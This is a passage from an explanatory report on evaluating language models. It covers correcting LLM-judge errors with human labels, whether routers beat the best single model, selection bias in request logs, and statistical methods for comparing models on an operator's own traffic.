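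Using separate labels removed the false confidence, but the result was still uncertain. With Mistral Large as judge, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points because J for Gemma's answers was only 0.09. PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated the lead, and its intervals still missed the true value. When a judge is this weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled sample, so part of the overstatement may be due to chance in the single random split.

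Some of the judges' apparent errors may also come from the study's design. The answer key counts a lucky guess as correct, while the judges were told to pass only sound and sufficient reasoning. An operator faces the same problem when people and the judge grade by different standards.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. The biology results clearly fail this check. The math results pass because the intervals for the difference included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind when the models were practically tied. PPI++ with separate labels put the gap at less than 1 point. An operator willing to accept a 3-point gap would have ruled out Gemma based on the shared correction.

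In law, by contrast, the raw scores were far too high, but they correctly put Gemma ahead of Qwen. Mistral Large passed about 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when the true rates were 33% and 31%. The two errors were nearly equal, so they cancelled out in the comparison, as in the lemma on shared errors. Fiedler considers this luck, and the other judge's raw scores put Qwen ahead.

An operator needs human labels for each model's answers to check whether the models can share a calibration set, and collecting them uses up much of what sharing would save. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) instead adjusts the judge's predictions of which answer people will prefer. The adjustment limits the average error within many groups of comparisons at once, such as those involving models from the judge's own family, and it improved the predictions on several sets of human preferences.

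### Why a judge often saves at most half the labels

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how much any of these corrections can reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose each answer is either good or bad, people label a random sample, and the judge grades any number of other answers. Suppose also that the correction method is unbiased, meaning its estimate is right on average whatever the judge's error rates. If the judge agrees with people on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the model being tested gives good answers, the method needs at least half as many human labels as an evaluation without a judge.

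The proof compares the uncertainty about an answer before and after the judge's verdict:

1. Without a judge, the variance of a single grade is θ(1 − θ). The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to this variance.
2. Replace each verdict by the share of answers with that verdict that are good, and call the share s. The variance that remains is the average of s(1 − s), which can be called M.
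3. Someone who guessed "good" with probability s would be wrong with probability 2s(1 − s), or 2M on average. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes at least as many errors as the model, this error rate is at least the model's failure rate, 1 − θ. So M is at least (1 − θ)/2.
4. The share of the original variance that remains is therefore at least [(1 − θ)/2] / [θ(1 − θ)] = 1/(2θ). Since θ can't exceed 1, this is at least one half.

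For a model that succeeds 90% of the time, at least 1/1.8, or 56%, of the labels are still needed, so the judge can save at most 44%. The lenient judge from the running example agrees with people on 89% of Large's support answers, but it would save only 7% of the labels because it passes most bad answers along with the good ones.

If the judge makes fewer errors than the model, the limit on savings is higher. When it makes half as many errors, the company might need only a quarter of the labels. In practice the savings are often much smaller than the limit. The judge in the example with models A and B is slightly more accurate than either model, yet it saves only 31% of the labels for A and 17% for B. Dorner and colleagues compared judges with true grades on MMLU and with expert preferences on MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail grades, a judge could save more than half the labels only when a leading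 model of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

The limit doesn't apply when grading is much easier than answering. GPT-5 made almost no errors in grading math answers when its prompt included the correct answer. If it graded a model that fails a fifth of such questions, GPT-5 would make about one thirtieth as many errors as that model, and human labels would hardly be necessary. A strong judge may also greatly reduce the number of human labels needed when it grades a cheap model that often fails, as Small does in coding.

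The theorem also does not cover methods that accept some bias, such as that of Shen and colleagues, or methods that assume the judge's error rates are already known. If Se and Sp were the same for every model, the company could label one model's answers thoroughly and evaluate all later models without new labels. Fiedler's biology results show that this assumption is risky.

Choosing which answers to label can help a little more. Dorner and colleagues divided MMLU into its 57 subjects and found that the limit still held in nearly all of them. The theorem applies to one model's score. When two models answer the same requests, some of the judge's errors may cancel, so a method designed to estimate the gap between their scores can do better than correcting each score separately.

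Even if the judge saves few labels, the labels can prevent a serious mistake, such as giving the support work to Small because of the lenient judge's raw scores. With 200 labels per model and PPI++, the chance that Small still appears to be within 3 points of Large is about 1 in 50. But Medium, which is only 2 points behind Large, has a more than 1 in 3 chance of appearing to be more than 3 points behind. The company would then pay for Large unnecessarily.

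## Do routers built on these scores beat simply using one good model?

Choosing a model for the support work is a single decision, and a company can collect a few hundred labels for it. A router chooses a model for every request, so it needs an estimate of how well each model handles each kind of request it distinguishes. It is worth running only if it beats the best single model, the baseline that sends every request to the model with the highest average score. It can do so by being more accurate or by costing less at the same accuracy.

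### How a router learns from past scores

Most routers learn from a record of past requests that shows how well each model answered each one. Clustering is among the simplest methods:

1. An embedding model turns each past request into a list of numbers, so that requests on similar subjects get similar lists.
2. A standard algorithm sorts the requests into clusters, which are groups with similar lists. One cluster might hold algebra problems and another refund questions.
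3. For each cluster, the router averages each model's past scores. The result is a quality table with clusters in place of workloads.
4. When a new request arrives, the router finds the cluster nearest to it and picks the model with the best average there.

If price matters too, the router needs a rule for trading it against quality. Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, a study by researchers at NVIDIA, give each model k the score

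s(k) = λ · p(k) − (1 − λ) · c(k).

Here p(k) is the model's estimated chance of success on the request, c(k) is its estimated price, scaled so that the cheapest model has 0 and the most expensive 1, and λ sets how much accuracy counts. Suppose the company in the running example trains a router whose three clusters happen to match its three workloads, and sets λ to 0.9:

| Model | Coding | Support | Summaries |
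|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large | 0.620 | 0.710 | 0.728 |
| Medium | 0.608 | 0.770 | 0.797 |
| Small | 0.405 | 0.720 | 0.810 |

Picking the highest score in each column gives the allocation the company already had: Large for coding, Medium for support and Small for summaries. Coding would instead go to Medium if λ were between about 0.47 and 0.89, and to Small if λ were lower.

This router does nothing that a fixed table of assignments couldn't do. To improve on the table, it has to find groups of requests within a workload that are better sent to a different model. But smaller groups give noisier averages. With 500 support requests per model, Small had about a 0.1% chance of appearing to be within 3 points of Large. If the router splits those requests into ten equal clusters, the chance rises to about 16% in each cluster, even if each model's true success rate is the same in every cluster.

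### The leading routers perform alike

Li and colleagues used LLMRouterBench to compare ten routing methods in two settings. In the first, the routers chose among the 20 small models of similar size and were scored only on accuracy. In the second, they chose among 13 larger models with very different prices.

Among the small models, the four leading methods had nearly equal results. One of them, Avengers, relies mainly on clustering and needs no neural-network training. Replacing the embedding model with much weaker ones made no significant difference to the three methods tested.

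All of these routers did badly on requests that few models could solve. For 410 of the test queries (11.9%), at most three of the 20 models gave a correct answer. On these, Avengers chose a model with a correct answer 24.6% of the time, and another leading router, EmbedLLM, did so 23.2% of the time. A random choice would have succeeded at most 15% of the time, so the routers had learned only a little about which model to choose. If every query counts equally, perfect choices on these 410 would have raised Avengers' overall accuracy by up to 9 percentage points.

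In the setting with larger models, the best routers reached an average accuracy up to 4% higher than that of GPT-5, the best single model, or matched its accuracy while costing up to 31.7% less. Several other routers failed to beat GPT-5. Some, especially those that choose between only two models, couldn't save money without losing accuracy.

OpenRouter's automatic router did worst, with an average accuracy 24.7% below GPT-5's. It chose from OpenRouter's own, much larger set of models, which the researchers couldn't change, so the result reflects that set as well as the router's choices. The test was run in January 2026 or earlier, and the service may have improved since.

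### Why one model per dataset does almost as well

Li and colleagues also calculated the accuracy of sending each dataset to the one model that scored highest on it. The leading routers came close to that accuracy but gained little beyond it, so most of their advantage seems to come from telling apart broad subjects such as mathematics and code. A weak embedding model can do that, which would explain why better ones didn't help.

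*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026) found a more wasteful form of the same habit. It tested routers trained on 80,000 human votes between pairs of answers and 120,000 examples judged by GPT-4. Each router chose between GPT-4o and a much weaker model. The tests included easy questions that the weaker model could answer equally well, such as "Calculate 15 - 62?". One router sent all of these simple sums to GPT-4o, along with all 1,000 problems from a set of arithmetic word problems and 99.8% of a set of easy programming exercises, but only 20% of the writing prompts in another benchmark. The router had apparently learned to send mathematics and code to the strong model without learning which of those questions need it.

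Estimating difficulty directly may not work any better. LiteLLM, which makes software for calling many providers' models, promotes routing but published a poor result for one of its own routers. The router uses fixed rules to score a prompt's complexity from features such as code and explicit requests for reasoning. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* tested how well this score predicted when a cheap Gemini model would give a worse answer than the most expensive one, and reports an AUC of 0.524. AUC is the chance that a prompt on which the cheap model fell short has a higher score than one on which it was good enough, so guessing would give 0.5.

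The rules did not accurately predict which prompts were hard for the cheapest model. They sent it 97% of chat prompts, but it was good enough for only 50% of them. On reasoning questions with checkable answers, it was good enough 90% of the time. LiteLLM measured the AUC on only 100 prompts, so the score may still be weakly related to difficulty, but no threshold it tried did better than always predicting that the cheapest model would be good enough.

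If an operator already knows which workload each request belongs to, as GitLab does when a programmer clicks a particular feature, a fixed table assigning a model to each workload should provide most of the benefit of these routers. A router can add more when all kinds of requests arrive through the same chat window and must be sorted, though even then sorting them by subject may be enough.

### Training a router on a judge's scores

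Li and colleagues had answer keys or tests for most of their data. Operators seldom have either for their own requests, so they may have to train their routers on a judge's scores. A router trained this way learns the judge's mistakes along with the models' strengths.

In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) measured how inaccurate such scores can be. Four Gemma 4 models of increasing size answered 51,689 queries from six benchmarks, and a judge scored all 206,756 answers as 0, 1 or 2, with 2 meaning correct and complete. For two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and MedQA (medical exam questions), the researchers also compared the chosen letter with the answer key, a method known as exact matching.

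| | MMLU, judge | MMLU, exact matching | MedQA, judge | MedQA, exact matching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Largest model | 58.3% | 82.1% | 88.8% | 83.3% |
| Smallest model | 42.4% | 53.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Gap (points) | 15.9 | 28.9 | 50.7 | 40.4 |

The judge scored the largest model 23.8 points too low on MMLU and 5.5 points too high on MedQA. It also understated the gap between the models on MMLU and overstated it on MedQA, so an operator using the budget rule could spend too little on work like MMLU and too much on work like MedQA.

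Part of the difference on MMLU comes from a limit on answer length rather than the judge's error. Garg and Sagtani limited answers to 256 tokens, which cut off 65% of them. If a model named the right letter and then ran out of tokens while explaining it, exact matching counted the answer as correct, but a judge told to reserve full marks for complete answers could reasonably give it a 1. If the model reasoned first and never reached a letter, exact matching usually left the answer out. Counting those answers as wrong would lower the largest model's accuracy to about 77.7% and its difference from the judge's score to 19.4 points. The researchers didn't repeat the test with a longer limit, so it's unclear how much of the remaining difference the limit caused.

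The MedQA result is clearer evidence of judge error. A 512-token limit cut off 57% of those answers too, but truncation can't explain scores that are too high. Even if every unreadable answer from the largest model was correct, the judge must have given full marks to wrong answers on at least 5% of the questions. Garg and Sagtani attribute these errors to the answers' confident, well-structured medical prose.

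The judge had the same weights as the second-largest of the four models, so some of the answers it graded were its own. It doesn't seem to have favoured these much over the largest model's. Its scores for its own answers were 22.6 points below exact matching on MMLU and 5.9 points above it on MedQA, and the differences for the largest model's answers were within about a point of these. This comparison would not reveal a preference for a style that both models share.

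To train routers, Garg and Sagtani labelled each query with the cheapest model that had received full marks from the judge. If the judge withholds full marks from a correct answer by the largest model, the query isn't labelled with that model when it should be. They trained three routers on 12,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The smallest model was the correct label for 79.3% of the test queries, and all three routers learned to pick it almost every time, which gave them an accuracy of 79.3% to 79.4%. A router trained on random numbers instead of the queries' features did just as well.

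The main cause of this collapse is that the routers were rewarded for matching labels. When one label is right four times in five and the query gives little hint of the exceptions, always choosing that label earns the most reward. The reward also treats every mistake as equally bad, although paying slightly too much for a good answer may matter far less than getting a wrong one. The judge's errors on Alpaca may have contributed, but Alpaca has no answer key to check them against. Its errors on MMLU can't have contributed, because the training data contained no MMLU questions.

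When the researchers changed the objective to give all four labels equal weight, the router stopped collapsing and began to use every model. They conclude that the task can be learned, but this router found the right label for only 31% of queries on average across the four labels, compared with 25% for guessing.

A collapsed router, which sends nearly every query to one model, looks respectable on Alpaca. But sending every question to the smallest model on MedQA would give about 43% accuracy by exact matching, compared with 83% for the largest. An operator can detect collapse by counting how often the router picks each model and comparing its results with those from always using the model it picks most.

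### Why the hindsight oracle promises too much

Routing studies often use a hindsight oracle to estimate how much a better router could gain. The oracle is an imaginary router that chooses after every model has answered, so a request counts as solved if any model solved it. For the larger models in LLMRouterBench, Varshney and colleagues put the best single model at 65.4% and the hindsight oracle at 89.3%. A better router could not close all of this 24-point gap.

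Suppose ten models each have a 10% chance of solving a request, and their successes are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.349 = 0.651.

If ten models each have an independent 10% chance of answering a question correctly, the hindsight oracle scores 65.1% because it gets ten attempts and keeps the best. A real router has to choose one model before it sees any answers, so it can't average more than 10%.

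The oracle's score also depends on whether the models succeed on the same requests. It would be 10% if all ten always succeeded or failed together, and 100% if no two ever succeeded on the same request. The models' individual success rates aren't enough to determine which case is closer to the truth.

The company's support work shows why one recorded answer per model isn't enough to tell whether a router would beat using Large alone. Large, Medium and Small succeed on 90%, 88% and 80% of support requests. If their failures were unrelated, at least one of them would succeed on 99.8%. If each model fails on its own fixed set of requests, a router that could recognize those requests might come close to 99.8%. But if every request is equally hard and failures are random, no router can beat Large's 90%. A log with one answer from each model would look the same in both cases.

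Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, used repeated answers to tell these cases apart. The data contain 30 answers from each of 11 open models to each of 1,198 questions from three benchmarks. For each question, Chen estimated each model's chance of success, then compared the highest chance with the chance that at least one model succeeds, assuming the models answer independently.

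| Benchmark | Best single model | Best model for each question | Any model correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| MATH-500 | 82.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science) | 50.4% | 82.7% | 87.8% |

The last two columns differ by 0.4, 3.5 and 5.1 points, which is how much the hindsight oracle overstates what a perfect router could achieve by committing to one model. These differences are far smaller than the 55 points in the ten-model example, partly because these models ran at a low temperature, which makes them give much the same answer each time.

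The middle column is still not a realistic target, because reaching it would require knowing every model's chance of success on every question. The 32-point gain on GPQA-Diamond looks especially doubtful because its questions have four answer options. If 11 models guessed independently, at least one would be right 96% of the time. A model that guesses correctly and repeats its guess in all 30 runs looks like a specialist on that question, but the question contains nothing a router could use to pick that model.

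Chen also built a simple router for MATH-500. For each new question, it found the 25 most similar questions in its training data and picked the model that had done best on them. On 100 held-out questions, its expected accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 80.0% for the single model that had done best on the training questions. One small test can't show which is better, but the router gained none of the 5 points that a perfect choice of model for each question would have added.

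### The winner's curse

The winner's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest noisy estimate to be worse than its estimate says. Suppose ten models all have a true success rate of 80%, and an evaluator tests each on 200 items. The standard error of each score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points.

Suppose ten models each have a true accuracy of 80% and are tested on 200 items, which gives each score a standard error of 2.83 points. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The apparent best model will therefore score about 84.4%, or 4.4 points too high, although it is no better than the others. With 50 items, the excess is more than 8 points. The excess is smaller when the models answer the same items and tend to get the same ones wrong.

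A clustering router repeats this selection in every cluster. If the operator estimates the router's benefit from the same scores used to choose the models, the estimate will show a gain of several points even when all the models are equally good. The operator can avoid this by measuring the gain on requests that weren't used to choose the models.

The winner's curse can also distort the single-model baseline. Li and colleagues chose the best single model after seeing all the scores, which makes their baseline slightly harder to beat than the model an operator would pick in practice. Chen did the same in a comparison across all the questions, but warns that choosing and measuring a model on the same data gives an optimistic baseline. For the router test, Chen therefore chose the single model using only the training questions.

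Hindsight can also inflate the routers' results. Most routers have a setting that trades accuracy against cost, and Li and colleagues calculated each router's accuracy gain at its highest-scoring setting. The reported gain of up to 4% is the best router's best result, so an operator who must choose the router and its setting in advance should expect less. Neither effect is likely to explain a deficit as large as OpenRouter's 24.7%.

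Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a remedy for the closely related problem of choosing among prompts. They repeatedly split the test items at random, use one part to set each candidate's weight and the other to score the candidates, and average the results over all the splits. In their experiments with 11 open models, reporting the winner's own score could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default. An operator could use the same procedure to compare a router with a single model, provided both are chosen on one part of the data and scored on the other.

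### The case for routing

*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest estimates of what routing could gain. The researchers ran 21 models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks and corrected for the winner's curse by estimating the result with an unlimited number of runs. They all list an affiliation with Martian, a company whose products have included a model router, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

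The best model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%. A perfect choice of model for each question would have averaged 88.8%, or 89.4% without the correction. That 6.4-point gain is on top of anything an operator could get by assigning one model to each benchmark. A perfect router could also match the best model's accuracy at 85% less cost on average, because a cheap model can answer many of the questions.

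Perfect routing would reduce the average error rate across the 16 benchmarks by 36%, from 17.6% to 11.2%. Fowler and colleagues report a larger reduction, 54%, because they average the percentage reductions for the individual benchmarks. Benchmarks where scores are already near the maximum raise this average. On one Python test, going from 97.4% to 99.5% counts as removing 80% of the errors, while going from 40.8% to 49.0% on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents, counts as removing 14%.

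The paper's title refers to a figure of 82%, which requires ten answers from each of the 21 models and a free judge that always recognizes a correct one. Generating those answers would cost about 55 times as much as using the best model, not counting the judge. All of these are upper limits on what routing could achieve, and the researchers did not build a router that reaches them.

Varshney and colleagues built a router that runs each request through an open model and uses that model's internal activity, instead of an ordinary embedding, to predict which candidates will answer correctly. It can also make predictions about closed models such as GPT-5, because it needs only their past results. They compared it with five other types of router on three sets of models, two from LLMRouterBench and one of newer models of different sizes, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

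| | LLMRouterBench, larger models | LLMRouterBench, small models | Newer mixed models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best single model | 65.4% | 71.2% | 82.2% |
| Hindsight oracle | 89.3% | 92.0% | 89.4% |
| Gain of NVIDIA's router (points) | +10.9 | +4.2 | +1.2 |
| Gains of the other five (points) | +2.7 to +8.3 | −4.4 to +2.8 | −5.9 to +1.1 |

On the larger models, every router beat the best single model, and NVIDIA's router closed 45.6% of the gap between that model and the hindsight oracle. No router can close the whole gap, so NVIDIA's captured an even larger share of the achievable gain. This result is much better than the gain of up to 4% that Li and colleagues found with data from the same benchmark. Part of the difference may come from averaging, because Li and colleagues give each dataset equal weight whatever its size.

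On the newer models, four of the six routers did worse than the best single model. NVIDIA's beat it by 1.2 points, or about 26 of the roughly 2,170 test questions. Every model got the same 52.5% of the questions right and the same 12.8% wrong, so the choice of model mattered on only about a third of them. If strong models keep becoming more alike in what they can solve, routing will improve accuracy less, and the main reason to do it will be price. NVIDIA's router cost 29.3% less on this set than the most expensive model, but the saving over the best single model could be different.

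### Routers on unfamiliar requests

All these results come from test questions that resemble the training questions. Varshney and colleagues also tested the routers on questions unlike those they were trained on. In one test, they trained the routers only on science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro and tested them on humanities and social science questions. In a harder one, they removed Humanity's Last Exam from the training data and tested the routers on it. The table shows how many points of accuracy each router lost compared with a copy trained on the full data.

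| Router | Humanities and social sciences | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---:|---:|
| NVIDIA's router | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| Separate predictor for each model | 0.4 | 26.2 |
| Joint predictor for all models | 1.3 | 12.1 |
| Matrix factorization | 4.1 | 22.6 |
| GraphRouter | 5.7 | 17.1 |

Four of the six routers lost little accuracy on the unfamiliar subjects, which is encouraging for an operator whose customers start asking about something new. But the questions were fairly easy for these models. The routers trained on the full data scored between 86% and 91%, so a poor choice of model often still led to a correct answer. The losses were much larger on Humanity's Last Exam, where a poor choice is more likely to lead to a wrong answer. The nearest-neighbour router lost least there, but it also had the lowest accuracy with the full training data, at 29.8%.

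A router can limit this damage by sending unfamiliar requests to a strong default model, as LiteLLM's other router does. It compares each prompt with labelled examples and, if none is similar enough, uses the default, which in LiteLLM's test was the most expensive Gemini model. LiteLLM tested this router on 300 prompts against a control that kept the complexity router's mix of cheap and expensive models but assigned them to prompts at random. The control cost about the same, so any advantage had to come from choosing the right model for each prompt.

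A judge compared the answers with the most expensive model's, and a score of 50% meant they were equally good. At one setting, the router scored 46.8% and the control 39.2%, so the router's choices helped. The complexity router, at 41.5%, was not clearly better than the control.

But the cheapest model, used for everything, reached 43.7%. It also correctly answered 81 of the 90 questions with checkable answers, one fewer than either the router or the most expensive model. Running all 300 prompts cost $0.25 with the cheapest model, $3.89 with the router and $9.32 with the most expensive model. An operator who compared the router only with the most expensive model would see a 58% saving and could miss that the cheapest model did nearly as well for a sixteenth of the router's cost.

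## How can an operator measure quality on its own requests?

A model's average score in the operator's log of past requests is the easiest estimate of its quality, but a weak model can have a higher average than a strong one because they answered different requests.

### Why logs mislead

Suppose half of the support requests in the running example are easy and half are hard. Medium solves 96% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones, and Small solves 95% and 65%. These rates average to the true figures of 0.88 and 0.80. Of 1,000 past requests, an old rule sent most of the easy ones to Small and most of the hard ones to Medium:

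| Model | Easy requests | Hard requests | Average in the log | True average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medium | 96 of 100 solved | 320 of 400 solved | 83.2% | 88% |
| Small | 380 of 400 solved | 65 of 100 solved | 89.0% | 80% |

Small leads by 5.8 points in the log, although it does worse on both kinds of request. If the company relied on the log, it would give Small the support work, and 40 fewer of every 1,000 requests across all its traffic would succeed. Logging more requests would make the figures more precise but would not correct the error.

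This error, called selection bias, occurs when something that influenced the choice of model also influenced the result. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes how it can happen when users choose the model themselves. A reader who likes short summaries may pick a model known for brevity and also rate its summaries more generously.

The company can correct the log if it knows the probability with which each request went to each model. An easy request had an 80% chance of going to Small and a hard one a 20% chance. The company therefore counts each of Small's easy successes 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each hard one 1/0.2 = 5 times:

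(380 × 1.25 + 65 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.80.

The same calculation gives 0.88 for Medium. *Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) combines this weighting with a prediction of each model's score, so the estimate is sound if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. The paper uses this method to train routers from logs that contain only the chosen model's result, and reports that ignoring selection bias made the routers considerably worse.

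The correction assumes that the log contains everything that influenced both the choice of model and the result, and that each model had some chance of receiving each kind of request. A fixed table like GitLab's breaks the second assumption, because it sends all requests of one kind to the same model.

Khosravi and Huo tested corrections of this type on LLMRouterBench. They measured loss as the quality an operator gives up compared with an allocation based on the true quality table. Trusting the log gave a loss of 0.0499. Weighting by the true probabilities reduced the loss to between 0.0327 and 0.0360, depending on the method, while weighting by estimated probabilities reduced it to between 0.0375 and 0.0435. None of the datasets they studied recorded the true probabilities. An operator that runs a router can log them now to avoid having to estimate them later.

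### Choosing requests at random

An operator can also remove selection bias by randomizing. It can send each request in a small share of its live traffic to a randomly chosen model, or re-run a random sample of past requests on every candidate. Either way, each model gets the same mix of easy and hard requests apart from chance, and the operator doesn't need to know which requests are hard.

In a live experiment, the company can see whether the customer's problem was solved, but some customers get a worse model. Re-running past requests harms nobody, but a test, an LLM judge or a person has to score the new answers because no customer sees them.

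Jin and Syrgkanis prove that an operator can use only a small live experiment and re-runs to estimate how well each model would do. The experiment shows how users rate particular answers when they haven't chosen the model, and the re-runs show which answers each model would give. Adding the log can reduce the noise in the estimate.

One study tested several estimation methods on news summaries by 20 models, which an LLM judge had scored, and built both the log and the randomized experiment by resampling these scores. With 20 randomized results, choosing a model for each article from the experiment alone lost 0.0170 of quality on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best method that also used a log of 2,000 entries lost 0.0128. With 200 randomized results, the experiment alone lost 0.0121, slightly less than the methods that used the log. A few hundred randomized results may be more useful than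 thousands of logged ones. The proof covers only single exchanges, because in a longer conversation the user's next message depends on the previous answer.

Random selection only determines which requests the judge scores, so it doesn't correct errors in the scoring. A judge that overrates Small by 0.08 will still put it at 0.88 in support.

Removing only the selection bias can make an allocation worse. On the Kuaishou video log, where clicks stand in for likes, Khosravi and Huo found that using the log uncorrected lost 1.76 likes per thousand views, while perfectly correcting for selection bias lost 2.01. The old system's preference for some groups of videos had partly cancelled the error from counting clicks instead of likes, and the correction removed that offset. The difference between the two losses is less than twice its standard error, so it could be chance, but the result shows why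 an operator has to check the scoring as well as the selection.

### A test in order

The company should define the outcome it wants before it sees any results. For customer support, the outcome might be that the customer doesn't write again about the same problem within a week. Re-running past requests can't produce this outcome, so the company also has to decide what an answer must contain to count as a success.

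The company then groups its requests into workloads. The product often does this already, because a click on "summarize" identifies the workload. The company can split a varied workload if each part has enough traffic to test.

Next, the company draws a random sample from each workload. The sample should cover at least a full week, since use differs between weekdays and weekends. Each sampled request should keep everything the model would have received, including earlier messages and tool results. Requests from the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, so it is better to take only one request from each conversation. The company sets part of the sample aside for a final check.

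The company can't test hundreds of models, but it can use public benchmark scores to rule out those that are far behind. The shortlist doesn't need an exact ranking, and including a model the company is unsure about takes only a few hundred extra answers.

Cursor, which makes a coding agent, built its own test after its engineers noticed that public scores no longer matched what developers thought of new models. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one task that consists of an error report and the single word "fix", and another that names the wrong part of the program as the cause of the problem. Anthropic published this account to promote Claude Fable 5, which set a new high of 72.9% on the test, but the tasks are still good examples of what public benchmarks leave out. The score was so high that Cursor's team suspected cheating and read the model's reasoning on the hardest tasks,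 which is a sensible precaution with any surprising result.

The company then runs every candidate on the same requests, using the product's own prompt and tools, and records the full cost. When LiteLLM tested three Gemini models, list prices were a poor guide to the actual bill. The most expensive model cost about 37 times as much as the cheapest, compared with 8 times at list prices. The middle model cost 14 times as much as the cheapest because it produced so many reasoning tokens, and it gave worse answers. A router configured from list prices would have sent it many requests, as both versions of LiteLLM's complexity router did.

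Finally, the company scores the answers, using executable checks where possible and an LLM judge elsewhere. People label a random sample of each candidate model's answers, so the company can correct the judge's errors separately for each model.

### Comparing two models on the same requests

Suppose the company tests models A and B on the same 400 requests. Both succeed on 300 and both fail on 40. Only A succeeds on 38, and only B succeeds on 22. The 340 requests with equal results don't affect the difference between the models, so A's lead is

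(38 − 22) / 400 = 0.04, or 4 points.

Its standard error is

√[ ((38 + 22)/400 − 0.04²) / 400 ] = 0.0193,

and the 95% interval is 0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.0193, or about 0.2 to 7.8 points.

A succeeded on 84.5% of the requests and B on 80.5%. If the models had achieved these rates on separate random samples of 400, the interval would have run from −1.3 to 9.3 points, and the company would have needed almost twice as many requests per model for the same precision.

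The interval shows that A is probably better, but not whether B is good enough. The company would tolerate a gap of 3 points, and the interval includes both a gap of 2, which would be acceptable, and a gap of 5, which would not. If the true gap is 4 points, the company would need about 5,700 requests to get an interval that excludes 3. It may be more sensible to accept the risk of using B, because a 4-point gap is only one point more than the company said it would tolerate.

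A small set of questions can reveal a large difference between models. On LiteLLM's 90 questions with checkable answers, the cheapest Gemini model got 20 right that the middle-priced one got wrong, and the reverse happened on 2. The cheapest model was therefore ahead by 20 percentage points, with an interval of about 11 to 29.

An operator can estimate the precision before paying for a test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is close to

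√[ p(1 − p) / n ],

where p is the accuracy of one of the models and n is the number of questions. With an accuracy of 80%, 400 requests give an interval of about ±3.9 points and 1,600 give ±2.

Wang also separated two sources of noise: the choice of questions, and variation in a model's answers to the same question. In paired comparisons, the second is usually larger, so averaging several answers to each question can help a lot. On HumanEval, which has only 164 questions, a difference between two typical models has to be about 8 points to be significant with one answer per question, but only 2 to 4 points when many answers are averaged.

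An operator with plenty of traffic does better to add new requests than to collect more answers to the same ones. New requests reduce both the noise from the choice of requests and the noise from variation in a model's answers to the same request. Suppose the second kind of noise is twice as large as the first, measured as standard errors. Five answers from each model to each of the 400 requests would narrow the interval for A's lead from ±3.8 to about ±2.3 points. One answer from each model to 2,000 requests would cost about the same and narrow it to ±1.7. Repeated answers are more useful for a rare workload, where new requests are scarce.

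Each additional model in a comparison raises the risk that one will appear better than another by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both paired comparisons and a correction for the number of comparisons. Three models make three pairs, so the simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by three. This widens the interval for A's lead to between −0.6 and 8.6 points, which means the company could no longer rule out a tie.

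Because of the winner's curse, the best score in the test probably overstates the winner's quality, so the company should compare the chosen model with the current one again on the requests it set aside. If the lead holds, the company can try the new model on a small random share of live traffic and measure the target outcome directly. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz report that Cursor combines tests on stored tasks with experiments on real usage.

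### Buying evidence only where it could change the allocation

With ten models and twenty workloads, testing every combination on 400 requests would take 80,000 answers. Khosravi and Huo propose a cheaper procedure called CASE (causal active sequential experimentation), which starts from the log and adds random re-runs only where they could matter:

1. The operator averages the log's scores for each model on each workload.
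2. For each model, it picks one workload, draws requests from it at random, runs the model on them and scores the answers. The log average minus the random average shows how much the log overstates the model.
3. It subtracts this difference from the model's log averages on the other workloads. Where it has random results, it uses them directly. Once a model has random results on several workloads, it subtracts the average difference.
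4. It finds the best allocation and applies the two-solve test. If the allocation passes, the operator stops.
5. If the allocation fails, the operator looks for its closest rival. It tries each other model on each workload, re-optimizes the rest, and finds the change that costs the least estimated quality. It then buys random results for one of the two models competing for that workload and returns to step 3.

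The operator also stops if it has spent its evidence budget.

Suppose Small's log averages are 0.54 in coding, 0.89 in support and 0.93 in summaries, and the company's estimates for Large and Medium are correct. Small averages 0.80 on random support requests, which is 0.09 below its log average, so the company subtracts 0.09 from Small's coding and summary averages. This gives the correct 0.45 in coding but 0.84 in summaries, where the true value is 0.90, because the log average for summaries was only 0.03 too high.

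With a budget of $3.80 per 1,000 requests, using Medium for everything now appears to average 0.853, and the correct allocation 0.852. The two options use different models for coding and summaries, so under CASE the company collects its next evidence on those tasks and none on support. Once the company re-runs a random sample of summaries on Small and finds a success rate of 0.90, the correct allocation again appears to have the higher average.

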